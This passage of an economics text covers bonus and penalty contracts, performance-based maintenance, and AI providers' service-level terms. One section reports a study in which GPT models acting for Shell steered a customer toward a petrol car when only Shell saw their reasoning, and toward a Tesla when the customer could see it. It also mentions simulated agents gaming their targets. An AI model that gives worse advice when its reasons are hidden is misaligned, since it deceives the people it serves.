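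The manufacturer wanted to pay the bonuses in advance and take back whatever the dealers failed to earn. Pierce and colleagues persuaded it to test the idea first. For four months, 140 dealers received their bonuses in advance, $37,395 a month on average, while 154 received them afterwards as usual. The dealers paid in advance sold 2.31 fewer cars a month. The standard error was 1.34, so the true effect could plausibly lie between about five fewer cars and a third of a car more. This makes a worthwhile gain from prepayment unlikely, though it doesn't prove that prepayment did harm. Prepayment also costs the manufacturer money, since it amounts to an interest-free loan.

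The threat of repayment changed how dealers behaved. Fewer of them finished a month just short of the threshold for the larger bonus. Some sold enough extra cars to pass it, while others sold fewer and seem to have turned to the other group of models. These changes cancelled out on average. The overall drop came from the group with the smaller bonus, where dealers had less to lose.

Pierce and colleagues conclude that a penalty motivates people to avoid it, which need not mean working harder. If the only way to avoid it is to produce more, as when a student encodes words, penalty wording can only help. But a dealer can also avoid it by bringing a sale forward, delaying it or steering the customer to another model. A server contractor that had already received its bonus might likewise be keener to put off a risky upgrade until the next month.

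### Cheating to keep the money

Misreporting is another way to avoid a loss. In an experiment that IZA World of Labor describes, 259 students had five minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to ten, in up to 20 puzzles. Some earned €1.50 for each puzzle they solved. Others received €30 at the start and had to return €1.50 for each one they didn't solve. When the experimenters checked the answers, the students with the penalty solved about 2% more, a difference that could be due to chance. When the students marked their own work and then shredded it, those with the penalty reported solving 76% more. A client that lets its provider measure its own uptime faces much the same risk of misreporting.

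Combining bonuses with penalties may make people more likely to accept bribes. In a version of the exam-marking experiment, one of the exam papers contained money and a note asking the marker to find few mistakes. Markers whose contracts had both a bonus and a penalty were more likely to take the money than those with only one, and they found fewer mistakes. This is a single experiment and it did not test service agreements, but many of those agreements contain both bonuses and penalties.

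An unclear penalty also motivates less. *Ambiguous Sticks and Carrots* reports that employees under a penalty contract made less effort when they didn't know how much a given performance would earn them, apparently because they were optimistic about their pay. A contractor that expects to avoid a service credit by negotiating may also make less effort.

### Bonuses that nobody has to pay

All these contracts promised payments that the participants could count on. *Fairness and Contract Design* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2007) studied promises that the client was free to break. According to the experiment's instructions, the participants were undergraduates at two universities in Munich. In some sessions, those playing the client chose between an explicit incentive contract, which backed the demand for effort with an enforceable fine, and a bonus contract, which announced a bonus for satisfactory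 work but did not oblige the client to pay it. In other sessions, the alternative to the explicit contract was a trust contract, which paid a generous wage in advance and relied on the provider to work hard in return.

The bonus contracts worked best, followed by the explicit contracts and then the trust contracts, even though no client would pay a voluntary bonus and no provider would work for one if everyone were selfish. The clients seem to have understood this, since most chose the bonus contract when they could. *Contracts, Fairness, and Incentives*, an earlier version of the study by Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, reports that clients even preferred a voluntary bonus on its own to a contract that combined the two kinds of incentive.

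The running example helps explain why a voluntary bonus can work when a generous wage doesn't. The bonus contract needs enough clients to be fair, whereas the trust contract needs the particular provider to be fair. Suppose three clients in four keep their promises, and the provider can't tell which. A promised bonus of 66.7 is then worth 50 to the provider on average, which is enough for even a completely selfish provider to choose high effort. If the client instead uses the trust contract and pays 45 in advance, a selfish provider makes a low effort and keeps 35 after costs.

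By the same arithmetic, a voluntary bonus leaves an honest client with less than an enforceable one. The client would pay 60 on average for high effort and keep 30, while an enforceable bonus of 50 would leave it 45. If only half of all clients kept their word, the promised bonus would have to be 100, and the honest client would keep nothing. Voluntary bonuses are therefore most useful for work that a court cannot judge. Fehr and Schmidt's *Fairness and Incentives in a Multitask Principal-Agent Model* reports a related experiment in which the provider had two tasks and the contract could cover only one. Almost all providers who received a fixed rate for the measured task neglected the other. With a voluntary bonus, many clients rewarded good work on both tasks, and providers who expected this did both well. The law firm that can measure speed but not accuracy might do better with a discretionary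 bonus than with a rate per document.

### A fine that made people later

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found that a penalty increased the behaviour it was meant to discourage. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. According to an early draft of the paper, they counted the late parents for four weeks, after which the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late and kept it for twelve weeks. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall when the centres dropped the fine.

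One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise that the original arrangement was incomplete because it didn't specify a consequence for lateness. Parents might have imagined something worse than a fine of 10 shekels.

A small service credit could have the same effect. Suppose the contractor in the running example has a flat fee, but its engineers are ashamed of a bad month and would give up 60 to avoid one. High effort reduces the chance of a bad month by 0.4, which is worth 24 to them and costs 20, so they make the effort. The client now adds a credit of 10 for a bad month, and the engineers come to feel that paying it makes up for the bad month, so they are no longer ashamed. High effort then gains them 4 and still costs 20, so they stop making it. The client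 would need a credit of 50 to get back the effort it used to receive without one, and removing the credit might not restore the old attitude.

The day-care experiment is strong evidence against token penalties but not against large ones, because it tested only a small fine. The parents who paid the fine were the centres' customers, so the experiment is closer to a client delaying its contractor than to a contractor failing its client.

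### Buyers, sellers and the division of the gain

Bigoni, Spagnolo and Valbonesi (2014), in *Sticks and Carrots in Procurement*, studied these questions in a setting closer to trade between firms. Participants played buyers and sellers who could choose their trading partners, trade with them repeatedly and build a reputation. As in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment, the contract could cover only one of two tasks. Bonuses and penalties both greatly increased effort on the task in the contract and reduced effort on the other task only a little.

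According to the working-paper version, bonuses and penalties were equally efficient, but buyers made more generous offers when they used bonuses, which left sellers with more of the surplus. Buyers therefore preferred penalties. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that this may be why penalties are so common in procurement, whereas employers mostly use bonuses.

The wording affected the division here, although in theory it should not, because a client that offers a bonus can lower the fixed fee to compensate. Perhaps buyers who offer a bonus do not think to lower the fee. This suggests that wording has an influence that neither the equal-fraction solution nor Nash's includes, though it isn't a direct test of either, since competition and reputation also affected the terms.

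People also find it hard to write the contracts that theory recommends. In *The Use of Non-monotonic Contracts in a Single Period Game* (Flannery and Roberts, 2018), students playing the client set payments for low, medium and high results, which were worth 12, 36 and 48 to the client.

| Provider's effort | Cost | Chance of a low result | Chance of a medium result | Chance of a high result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
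| Low | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| High | 12 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A high result depends only on luck, so the client's best contract pays 16 units for a medium result and nothing for any other. This leaves the client 27 units on average, compared with 21 if it pays nothing and accepts low effort. The provider started each round with 20 units, and ten units were worth a dollar. When students offered contracts to other people, only 15% of the contracts paid more for a medium result than for a high one. The share was 33% when the provider was a computer that chose the effort with the higher expected profit.

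The clients still earned more from the human providers. Clients often offered contracts that covered the cost of effort but gave the provider no financial reason to make it, and the human providers often made the effort anyway. Failing to find the best contract therefore cost clients less than the theory implies. Flannery and Roberts also describe an earlier experiment by Keser and Willinger, in which about 30% of providers' choices did not maximise their expected profit. But in two experiments from 1992 that gave clients only a few contracts to choose from, both sides very often behaved as the theory predicts.

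### From students to companies

Unlike these participants, a company negotiating a large contract has lawyers and accountants who can work out that a fee with a penalty pays the same as a bonus. It also sets the price, and a provider that dislikes penalties can ask for a higher fee. Experimental evidence of that dislike is mixed. The students in Hannan and colleagues' experiment generally preferred the bonus, as did two thirds of the 268 students in another experiment who tried both contracts. But online workers in a study reported by IZA World of Labor were 25% more likely to accept a job with a penalty than the same job with a bonus.

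The experiment with car dealers is the best evidence that firms react to wording at all, since the dealers included family businesses and listed corporations and the sums were large. But only 24% of the 1,227 dealers the manufacturer invited agreed to take part. According to interviews, many of the others didn't want the trouble of accounting for money they might have to return. The dealers also had no say in the size of the bonus. A client should therefore not pay more for a contract because it calls the payments penalties, but it has good reason to check how else the provider could avoid the penalties.

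Voluntary bonuses probably work less well in companies than in experiments with students, who can simply pay what they promised. A manager has to explain to the finance department why the company should pay money it doesn't owe, and may have left by the end of a five-year contract. Podaneva's hospital has a better reason to keep its word, because it wants the maintenance firm to come back. The day-care lesson also depends on people, but it may carry over more easily, since a contractor's service often relies on engineers who do more than the contract requires.

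### Language models as parties to a contract

Economists have known for decades that people respond to pay, though not always as theory predicts. Whether an AI model responds to the terms of a contract is much less clear, and the early experiments didn't test it. In *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, Phelps describes a 2023 study with Rebecca Ranson in which OpenAI's models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted for people whose wishes conflicted with the models' training or with another party's interests. In one scenario, the user wanted to watch a Nazi propaganda film, and the model chose a romantic comedy every time. In another, the model represented the oil company Shell while helping an environmentally minded customer choose between an electric Tesla and a petrol-driven Porsche. The model chose the Porsche when only Shell would see its reasons, but was more likely to choose the Tesla when the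 customer would see them.

Both models are long out of date, and neither scenario varied payment. But the car example shows a model giving a client worse service when the client couldn't see why, which is another form of the hidden-effort problem.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested incentives with two language models on 60 tasks whose results a program could check. Over 240 runs, stating incentives in the prompt made no detectable difference to the success rate (p = 0.62). Changing the resources a model received raised the success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points from the wording, but not one of 40 points.

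The extra resources were a poor choice for a client that cares only about the cost per success. If an ordinary run costs 1, each success costs 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, without the extra resources and 4.8 with them. They reduce the cost per success only if the ordinary success rate is below 1 / 4.8, or about 21%, which matches Su's break-even point. They may still be worthwhile where failure is expensive. In this case they produce 0.4 more successes per run for an extra 3.8, so the client gains if avoiding one failure is worth more than 9.5 times the cost of an ordinary run.

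Su regards such resources as an incentive for AI agents that keep a memory and a record of their work, provided the agents can use the resources. But a model with more computing power will do better on hard tasks whether or not it responds to rewards, so the experiment is better evidence about capability than about motivation. Su also simulated workloads of 3,000 tasks, in which the full system of rewards and checks cut the rate at which agents gamed their targets from 33% to 12%. Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives, so this result can't show that real models would.

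Sreenivas and Larson's algorithms, which learned from their earnings, responded to payment, but Xu and colleagues' simulated employees succeeded no more often when they were only told a goal. A promise in a prompt doesn't change what a trained model has learned to do, and the model has no bank account to receive a bonus. Even on the blockchain platforms that Phelps describes, which pay AI agents for useful work and confiscate deposits for bad work, the agent's operator receives or supplies most of the money. A client's contract therefore has to motivate the company that runs the model. That company can respond by choosing a better model, training it differently or giving it more computing time.

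## What records of real service contracts show

Companies have bought maintenance and computing under many kinds of contract, and some have let researchers study the results. The hardest part of such research is separating the effect of a contract from the effect of the kind of company that chooses it.

### Paying for aircraft that can fly

Airlines traditionally paid for parts and labour whenever an engine needed work. Under a *performance-based contract*, which Rolls-Royce sells as "Power by the Hour", the airline pays a fee for every hour its aircraft fly, and the supplier pays for repairs. In 2003, the US Department of Defense told its programme managers to adopt similar arrangements.

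*Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains* (Kim, Cohen and Netessine, 2007) models a supplier that chooses how many spares to stock and how hard to work at cutting costs. The customer cannot see either choice. If an aircraft part fails and the supplier has a spare, the aircraft flies again at once. Otherwise it waits for a repair.

Suppose two engines fail at random across a fleet each month, and each takes a month to repair. A grounded aircraft costs the airline 100 a month, and a spare engine costs 20 a month to keep.

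| Spare engines | Aircraft grounded on average | Cost of grounded aircraft | Cost of spares | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 114 | 20 | 134 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 54 | 40 | 94 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 22 | 60 | 82 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 8 | 80 | 88 |

Keeping three spares is best, but a supplier on a flat fee would keep none. If it paid half the cost of each grounded aircraft, it would keep two. If it paid the whole cost, it would keep three, and a fixed payment could compensate it for the expense. Kim and colleagues show more generally that when neither side minds risk, a fixed payment plus a performance incentive achieves the first best without cost sharing.

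If either side dislikes risk, no contract achieves the first-best outcome. The best available contract combines a fixed payment, reimbursement of part of the supplier's costs and a payment for performance. The reimbursement protects the supplier from unexpectedly expensive repairs, while the performance payment gives it a reason to stock spares. In calculations based on a fleet of military aircraft, if the customer minded risk less than its suppliers did, the best contract used more performance pay and less cost sharing as costs became more predictable.

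Availability can also improve because engines fail less often. A supplier that charges for parts and labour has little reason to prevent failures, since it profits from each repair. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Putting Performance-based Contracting to the Test*, most suppliers have preferred the traditional contracts, which earn them more.

There are also reasons to expect no difference in reliability. A supplier paid by the hour may find it cheaper to stock more spares than to improve the engine. Safety rules and concern for its reputation may keep its work at the same standard under any contract. An airline that no longer pays for repairs may treat its engines less carefully. In a 2008 survey of the aerospace industry, 33% of respondents said they had evidence that performance-based programmes improved performance or cut costs, 36% said they had none, and 31% thought it was too early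 to tell.

### Engines on two kinds of contract

Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine (2012), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, tested the question with Rolls-Royce's own records. The lead author's dissertation, *Services in Manufacturing Industries* (Guajardo Andrades, 2012), gives the details. The data cover 763 engines that were taken off an aircraft for work at least once between July 2002 and July 2007. Of these, 305, belonging to 48 customers, had at least one unplanned removal, usually because a part had failed.

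| | Parts and labour | Fee per flying hour |
|---|---|---|
| Engines with an unplanned removal | 65 | 240 |
| Their share of all engines on that contract | 39.9% | 40.0% |
| Average flying hours between unplanned removals | 6,016 | 6,575 |
| Average number of planned removals | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The engines on hourly contracts went about 9% longer between unplanned removals. In a simple regression that controls for differences in the engines and their owners, that advantage shrinks to 30 flying hours, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

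But the airlines chose their own contracts. An airline that works its engines hard has more to gain from a fee that covers every repair, just as a driver who expects accidents has more to gain from full insurance. The hourly contracts may therefore have attracted the engines most likely to fail. Guajardo and colleagues corrected for this in two steps:

1. They estimated each engine's chance of being on an hourly contract from the size and variety of the owner's fleet, whether the owner was American, and how long the engine model had been on the market.
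2. They added a term to the reliability regression that reflects how surprising the owner's actual choice was, given that estimate.

The correction raised the estimated effect of the hourly contract from 30 flying hours to 2,525 (95% confidence interval: 882 to 4,168). The improvement ranged from 25% to 40% across several versions of the analysis.

The published coefficients explain the difference. For an engine with a 79% chance of being on an hourly contract, which is about average, the correction lowers the expected time between removals by about 600 hours if the owner chose that contract and raises it by about 2,300 hours if the owner did not. The model therefore estimates that, on the same terms, engines on hourly contracts would have run about 2,900 fewer hours between removals than the others, and its estimate of the contract's effect includes making up that gap.

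The result is much less secure than its confidence interval suggests, because everything that predicts the choice of contract in the first step also appears in the reliability regression. The correction therefore depends on assuming that the unobserved influences on contract choice and reliability are jointly normal. A stronger test would use something that changed the choice of contract but had no other effect on reliability, such as a temporary discount on hourly contracts in some countries.

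The size of the effect also depends on how one measures reliability. A 2009 version of the study counted both planned and unplanned removals and put the improvement at 10% to 25%. Failures were rare under both contracts, and 82% of the 305 engines had only one unplanned removal in five years. Among the 56 that had more than one, the estimated effect was similar but no longer statistically significant. An analysis of all 763 engines produced a result consistent with the main one, but it used the same kind of correction.

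More frequent planned maintenance may explain part of the improvement. When the researchers did not control for planned removals, the estimated effect rose to 2,968 hours, so planned removals may account for about 15% of it. The rest could reflect better work at each visit, such as replacing parts before they fail.

The result is in the direction theory predicts, since a supplier that pays for breakdowns should prevent more of them. The data can't show whether the extra reliability was worth its cost, because Rolls-Royce provided no cost figures. They also can't show that the hourly fee was high enough. In Hezarkhani and colleagues' model, a fee per hour of uptime can still leave the supplier with too little incentive to maintain the machine.

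The median customer on the hourly contract had 12 engines covered, while the median customer on the traditional contract had two. This is harder to explain if the hourly contract is a form of insurance, because a single failure hurts small airlines more and they should therefore want it most. Guajardo Andrades suggests that larger fleets have larger repair bills to protect against. Small airlines may also have been offered worse terms, but the data do not include prices.

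### From price lists to performance measures

Early contracts for outsourced computing rarely paid for results. Aubert, Rivard and Patry examined the outsourcing decisions of 640 Canadian firms in 1994. In *The Structure of Incentives in a Major Information Systems Outsourcing Contract* (1995), they report that the contracts set prices, and many also set service levels, but very few contained incentive provisions.

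They then studied an exception, a large public organisation that had divided its computing among three suppliers. One was responsible for the overall design of the systems, another for databases and the third for running the software. A supplier that wrote a new program needed the others to approve its design and run it. Each supplier could therefore see the others' work, and had a reason to report poor work because it made its own job harder. The organisation also promised the suppliers years of further projects, which gave them an incentive to learn its business.

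This applies the informativeness principle, because the client gets evidence about effort from people well placed to judge it. But the account comes from the client's own information systems manager and includes no comparison with the results of a simpler contract. Three suppliers that work together for years might also learn to overlook each other's faults.

Aubert, Houde and colleagues (2003), in *Characteristics of IT Outsourcing Contracts*, studied which kinds of work have more detailed contracts. They wrote to senior computing staff at 1,496 Canadian organisations and received 200 replies. They counted how many of nine features each contract contained, including penalties, bonuses, a share of any gains and a right to end the contract for poor performance. Uncertainty and the difficulty of measuring the work were each rated on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of difficulty was associated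 with 0.46 fewer features, and each extra point of uncertainty with 0.34 fewer. Contracts that handed the work over permanently had about one more feature than temporary ones.

This is broadly what the theory predicts, since noisy measurement makes incentives more expensive. But the score is crude, because a contract with a token penalty gets the same point as one with a ruinous one, and features such as private arbitration count as much as bonuses.

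Evidence from other kinds of contract is less favourable to the theory. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani review studies of managers, sharecroppers and franchises in *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement*, and note that incentives are often stronger where there is more uncertainty. The formula for the best share of a noisy result predicts the opposite. One plausible reason is that a client can't give detailed instructions for unpredictable work, so it has to leave decisions to the provider and pay for results. Risky work may also attract providers that don't mind risk.

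### Contracts with several goals

Fitoussi and Gurbaxani's data come from a 2005 survey supported by their university's research centre and its industry sponsors. They approached 291 companies in North America and Europe that had outsourced computing for at least a year. Senior executives at 42 of them described 55 contracts, mostly by telephone. These companies were very large, with median revenue of $8.9 billion.

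| Performance measure | Share of contracts using it |
|---|---|
| Reduction in computing costs | 65% |
| Quality of computing services | 47% |
| Satisfaction of business units | 43% |
| Quality of the company's products or services | 40% |
| Satisfaction of computer users | 40% |
| Business costs | 40% |
| Satisfaction of the company's customers | 37% |

Nearly all the executives wanted to reduce costs, but they disagreed about how much quality mattered. The more important quality was relative to cost, the less likely the contract was to measure cost savings. The multitask theory predicts this, because rewarding savings can draw effort away from quality. Contracts that emphasized quality over other goals also used almost two more performance measures. When a contract had more measures than its goals would suggest, emphasizing quality had less effect in lowering the likelihood that costs were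 measured.

Each extra measure in a contract was associated with a score about 0.09 points lower, on a five-point scale, for how well the provider had met the client's expectations on quality. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani give an explanation that fits their model. A help desk judged only on speed can work faster by giving less thorough answers. If the client also measures thoroughness, the desk has to slow down, so its speed score drops even though the service as a whole improves. A client that expected both scores to stay high will be disappointed.

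A simpler explanation is that clients add measures when they expect trouble. The survey recorded the contracts and the outcomes at the same time, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani acknowledge that they can't separate cause from correlation. The theory is about the strength of the incentive, but they recorded which measures each contract used, not how much money depended on them.

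The two surveys counted different things. Aubert and colleagues found fewer features in contracts for work that was hard to measure, while Fitoussi and Gurbaxani found more measures in contracts that emphasised quality. Both findings can be true, because a client that cannot measure quality directly may track several rough signs of it without attaching a penalty or bonus to any of them.

Leaving a goal unmeasured is also risky. When Xerox outsourced its computing to the services company EDS, the contract had detailed measures for many goals but not for some important, less tangible ones. Some years later, Xerox felt that EDS had invested too little in those areas.

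Clients often pay for software development by time and materials. According to Fitoussi and Gurbaxani's summary, Kalnins and Mayer found that firms prefer these contracts when costs are hard to estimate in advance or quality is hard to judge afterwards. This agrees with the theory that incentives should be weaker when performance is hard to measure.

### Sales that arrive before the deadline

A provider near a threshold has more reason to make an effort than one far above or below it. Many salespeople and executives earn bonuses for reaching annual targets, so sales figures show the effect of this over a year. In 1998, Paul Oyer studied how manufacturers' sales vary over their financial years. According to Steenburgh's later work on sales bonuses, Oyer found that revenue tends to rise in the last quarter and dip in the first.

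Companies end their financial years in different months, so Oyer could separate the effect of the year end from that of the seasons, and found that seasons alone do not explain the pattern. Prices also moved with the financial year, as they would if salespeople offered discounts to close deals before a deadline.

Company totals can't show how much of the rise is extra work. Suppose a company would normally sell 100 units each quarter. If its salespeople persuade customers to order 10 units early, it sells 110 in the last quarter and 90 in the next, and gains nothing. If they work harder before the deadline and ease off after it, the figures could be the same. The totals also don't show whether salespeople or executives caused the change. Companies may also choose a year end that suits their business. Retailers, for example, often close their accounts in January, after the Christmas rush.

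Data on individual salespeople give more direct evidence of the cause. Misra and Nair (2011) studied a large maker of contact lenses whose salespeople earned quarterly bonuses. They found that sales were higher at the end of the quarter than at the start, and found evidence that salespeople made less effort early on. The bunching among Pierce and colleagues' car dealers suggests the same pattern.

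None of these records comes from an uptime contract, but a client could look for the same pattern in its own records. Suppose a contractor runs many sites, each with a monthly uptime target of 99.9%. If 40 monthly results fall just above the target and only five fall in an equally narrow band just below it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The contractor may have worked harder in months when a site was close to missing the target. It may also have postponed risky upgrades or recorded an outage as planned maintenance. To tell these explanations apart, the client would need its own uptime measurements and a log of when the contractor did the work.

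### Choosing easier work

A provider paid for results can also earn more by choosing work that is likely to succeed. Cragg (1997) found that when US job-training programmes rewarded providers for placing trainees in work, the providers enrolled people who were more likely to find a job anyway. Guajardo and colleagues describe a similar finding by Shen (2003) that performance-based contracts encouraged non-profit drug and alcohol clinics to select patients with less severe problems.

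These findings make success rates harder to compare. Suppose a programme places 50% of ordinary applicants and 80% of the most employable ones. If it raises the share of the most employable applicants from 20% to 60% of its intake, its success rate rises from 56% to 68% even if its training does not improve. A client that pays for successful AI answers would face the same problem if the provider could decline difficult requests.

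Selection is not always harmful. Another study of performance-based contracts in health care (Lu et al., 2003) found more referrals and a better match between patients' illnesses and the intensity of their treatment. Turning a patient away can be a good result if another provider can help them, but a single provider's success rate does not show whether this is the case.

### Payment by results in the age of AI

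The figures from 2005 are too old to show how common payment by results is in AI services. *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) is more recent and draws on public documents from McKinsey, Deloitte, Accenture, Palantir and Salesforce. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos chose firms that were heavily involved in AI and had disclosed enough about their pricing, so the sample can't show what share of contracts pay for results.

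The authors also drew ideas from informal conversations with three senior Accenture executives, but did not use the conversations as evidence. Accenture has given money to the Stanford laboratory where Brynjolfsson works. The authors say the gift was for general support and that the company had no right to review the paper.

Their argument is that AI changes what clients can see. When consultants use AI behind the scenes, the client finds it harder to tell what the work cost. When the client uses an AI system directly, records of its accuracy and uptime make the results easier to measure. In their model, a client that can observe both costs and results imperfectly should weight them according to

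$$\frac{\text{weight on results}}{\text{weight on costs}} = \frac{\text{variance of the cost measure}}{\text{variance of the results measure}}.$$

If the cost measure has a variance of 2 and the results measure has a variance of 4, results should get a third of the weight. If poor measurement accounts for 3 of those 4 units, perfect records would cut the variance of the results measure to 1 and raise its weight to two thirds.

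The remaining unit comes from events outside the consultant's control, such as a change in the market or a new advertising campaign. Better records of the AI system can't remove it, because they don't show what would have happened without the consultant. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect many contracts to keep combining payment for results with other kinds of payment. Kim and colleagues similarly concluded that in aircraft maintenance, the best contract for parties that dislike risk mixes the two.

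The five firms are only weak evidence for this prediction. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos used public examples both to develop their model and to check it, so some agreement was likely. They claim only that the match makes the model plausible. A stronger test would follow many contracts before and after clients gained better records of an AI system's results, and compare them with similar contracts where the records had not changed.

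## What AI providers promise and what audits find

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos studied firms that negotiate prices with large clients. Most companies that buy access to an AI model accept the provider's standard terms instead of negotiating. If those terms offer a remedy for poor service, it is usually a service credit.

### The published terms

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells access to models from several developers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) sets three uptime thresholds, and the credit increases as uptime falls below each one. Google sells its Gemini models to businesses under Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed on 30 June 2026. Microsoft (2025) covers the models in its Azure AI Foundry service in a long agreement for all its online services.

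The two best-known AI developers publish less. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9% uptime commitment for clients who pay extra for speed, but does not specify any compensation if OpenAI misses it. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the default service has only "best-effort availability". Anthropic no longer sells a more expensive tier with a 99.5% target, but still provides it to clients who signed up earlier.

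| Provider and date of terms | Uptime | Credit, as a share of the monthly bill | Deadline for claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock, October 2023 | 99.9% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, 100% below 95% | End of the second billing cycle after the incident |
| Google Cloud, Gemini, June 2026 | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | 10% below 99.5%, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95% | 30 days |
| Microsoft, AI Foundry, December 2025 | 99.9% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99% | 60 days |
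| OpenAI, Fast mode, 2026 | 99.9% | No amounts listed | – |
| Anthropic, standard tier, 2026 | None | None | – |

At Amazon, Google and Microsoft, a service credit is the client's only remedy for downtime. The client has to claim it, and the provider that would pay it decides whether the claim is valid. Amazon requires the client's request logs and the service's availability in every five-minute interval with a failure. Google also requires logs. Microsoft asks for a detailed description of the incident and typically takes up to 45 days to decide.

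All three exclude failures that are outside their control or caused by the client's own equipment or settings. These exclusions make sense under the informativeness principle, since such failures are weak evidence of the provider's effort. Other exclusions are harder to justify this way. Microsoft doesn't count maintenance that it announces five days ahead, although a provider can choose how much maintenance to do and when. AWS excludes outages that come from "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". Read broadly, this exclusion would cover many of the failures a client most wants to insure against.

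Some terms also require the client to guard against failures. The *Amazon SageMaker Service Level Agreement*, which applies to models that clients host on Amazon's machines, covers live requests only if the client runs the model on more than one instance (virtual machine). A client that rents only one instance to save money gets no credit if that instance fails.

Microsoft gives smaller credits for AI outages than for email outages. Its Exchange Online service credits 25% of the fee when uptime falls below 99.9%, 50% below 99% and 100% below 95%. A client whose AI model and email were both down for two days would get back a quarter of its AI bill and all of its email bill. This may be because email is a mature service whose failures Microsoft can predict, while demand for AI models is still hard to forecast. A provider will want to carry less of the risk when its performance is hard to predict.

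### What a longer outage costs the provider

In a 30-day month, AWS's three thresholds correspond to 43.2 minutes, 7.2 hours and 36 hours of downtime. Suppose a client pays $10,000 a month and loses $2,000 for every hour of downtime. The table shows the client's credit after a single outage in which every request fails.

| Length of outage | Client's loss | Credit from AWS | Credit from Google | Credit from Microsoft |
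|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 hour | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 4 hours | $8,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 8 hours | $16,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 35 hours | $70,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 37 hours | $74,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

As an outage goes from 7.2 to 36 hours, the provider owes no further credit under any of the three schedules. Any stepped contract has such a gap between thresholds, and here it lasts almost 29 hours. If AWS paid engineers overtime to end an outage after 10 hours instead of 30, it would save this client $40,000 but save itself nothing in credits. At the 35th hour, however, AWS has $7,500 at stake in the next hour.

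Credits also give the provider little reason to pay for prevention. Suppose spare capacity costs the provider $300 a month for each client and cuts the monthly chance of an eight-hour outage from 5% to 1%. The capacity saves the client an average of 0.04 × $16,000 = $640 a month, which is more than it costs, but it saves the provider only 0.04 × $2,500 = $100 in credits, or $50 if half the clients never file a claim.

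A provider that charges per token also loses sales while its service is down. For this client, those sales come to about $14 an hour, too little to change the calculation.

Lost clients are a much larger cost. The spare capacity pays for itself only if each outage would cost the provider at least $7,500 per client. The credit accounts for $2,500 of that, leaving $5,000. If a client brings in $4,000 of profit a month and would otherwise stay for two years, the provider loses $96,000 when that client leaves. An outage that makes the client just over 5% more likely to leave is enough to justify the spending. On these figures, the fear of losing business could easily motivate the provider more than the credit does, and a provider with small credits may still work hard to prevent outages.

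It is less clear how strong that fear is in practice. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the Claude API, the interface through which programs use Anthropic's models, was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption, which the institute calls substandard for business services. If availability were that low every month, AWS's schedule would give a client back a tenth of its bill. The institute suggests that reliability could become critical when companies choose a provider. If so, reputation will discipline providers more than it has so far. But a client that has built its product around one model may tolerate a lot of downtime before it switches, and when computing capacity is scarce, the provider can quickly sell a departing client's share to someone else.

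### How providers count downtime

Two providers can promise the same uptime and owe different credits for the same fault because they measure uptime differently. Microsoft calculates the share of requests that fail in each minute and averages it over the period. AWS does much the same with five-minute intervals. Google counts a minute as downtime if more than 5% of requests fail, but only if this continues for at least five minutes in a row.

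Microsoft's *Azure status history* records that requests to OpenAI's models on Azure failed intermittently between 09:39 and 17:05 UTC on 29 May 2026 (446 minutes). Under Microsoft's Foundry formula, a customer gets a 25% credit for a fault of that length only if at least about 97% of requests fail throughout. The credit is 10% if half fail, and there is none if fewer than about one in ten fail.

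| Fault in a 30-day month | Credit from AWS or Microsoft | Credit from Google |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of requests fail for 446 minutes | None | 25% |
| 4% of requests fail all month | 25% | None |
| 150 total outages of four minutes each | 25% | None |

Google's rule favors clients after a long partial failure but puts them at a disadvantage after many short ones. A provider under that rule would gain from restarting a faulty system every four minutes, even if each restart briefly cut off all users. There is no sign that Google does this, and a client would notice if it did.

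The AWS and Microsoft formulas have a different weakness. Both count an interval in which the client sent no requests as free of errors. A client that notices an outage and moves its work to another provider after ten minutes therefore has only ten minutes of recorded downtime and gets no credit, while one that keeps sending requests to the failed service for eight hours gets 25% of its bill back. The client gets more credit for the less sensible response, although avoiding the losses from an outage will usually be a much stronger reason to have a backup.

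### Promises about speed

None of these terms guarantees a correct answer. AWS counts a request as failed only if it returns a particular error code, so a request that returns a wrong answer counts as successful. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides the service and its answers "as is", and the client is responsible for checking whether an answer suits its purpose. Anthropic limits its liability to the previous 12 months' fees and excludes lost profits. For the client that pays $10,000 a month, the limit would be $120,000, far more than any service credit. But to get damages, a client first has to show a breach, which is difficult when the contract guarantees neither accuracy nor uninterrupted service.

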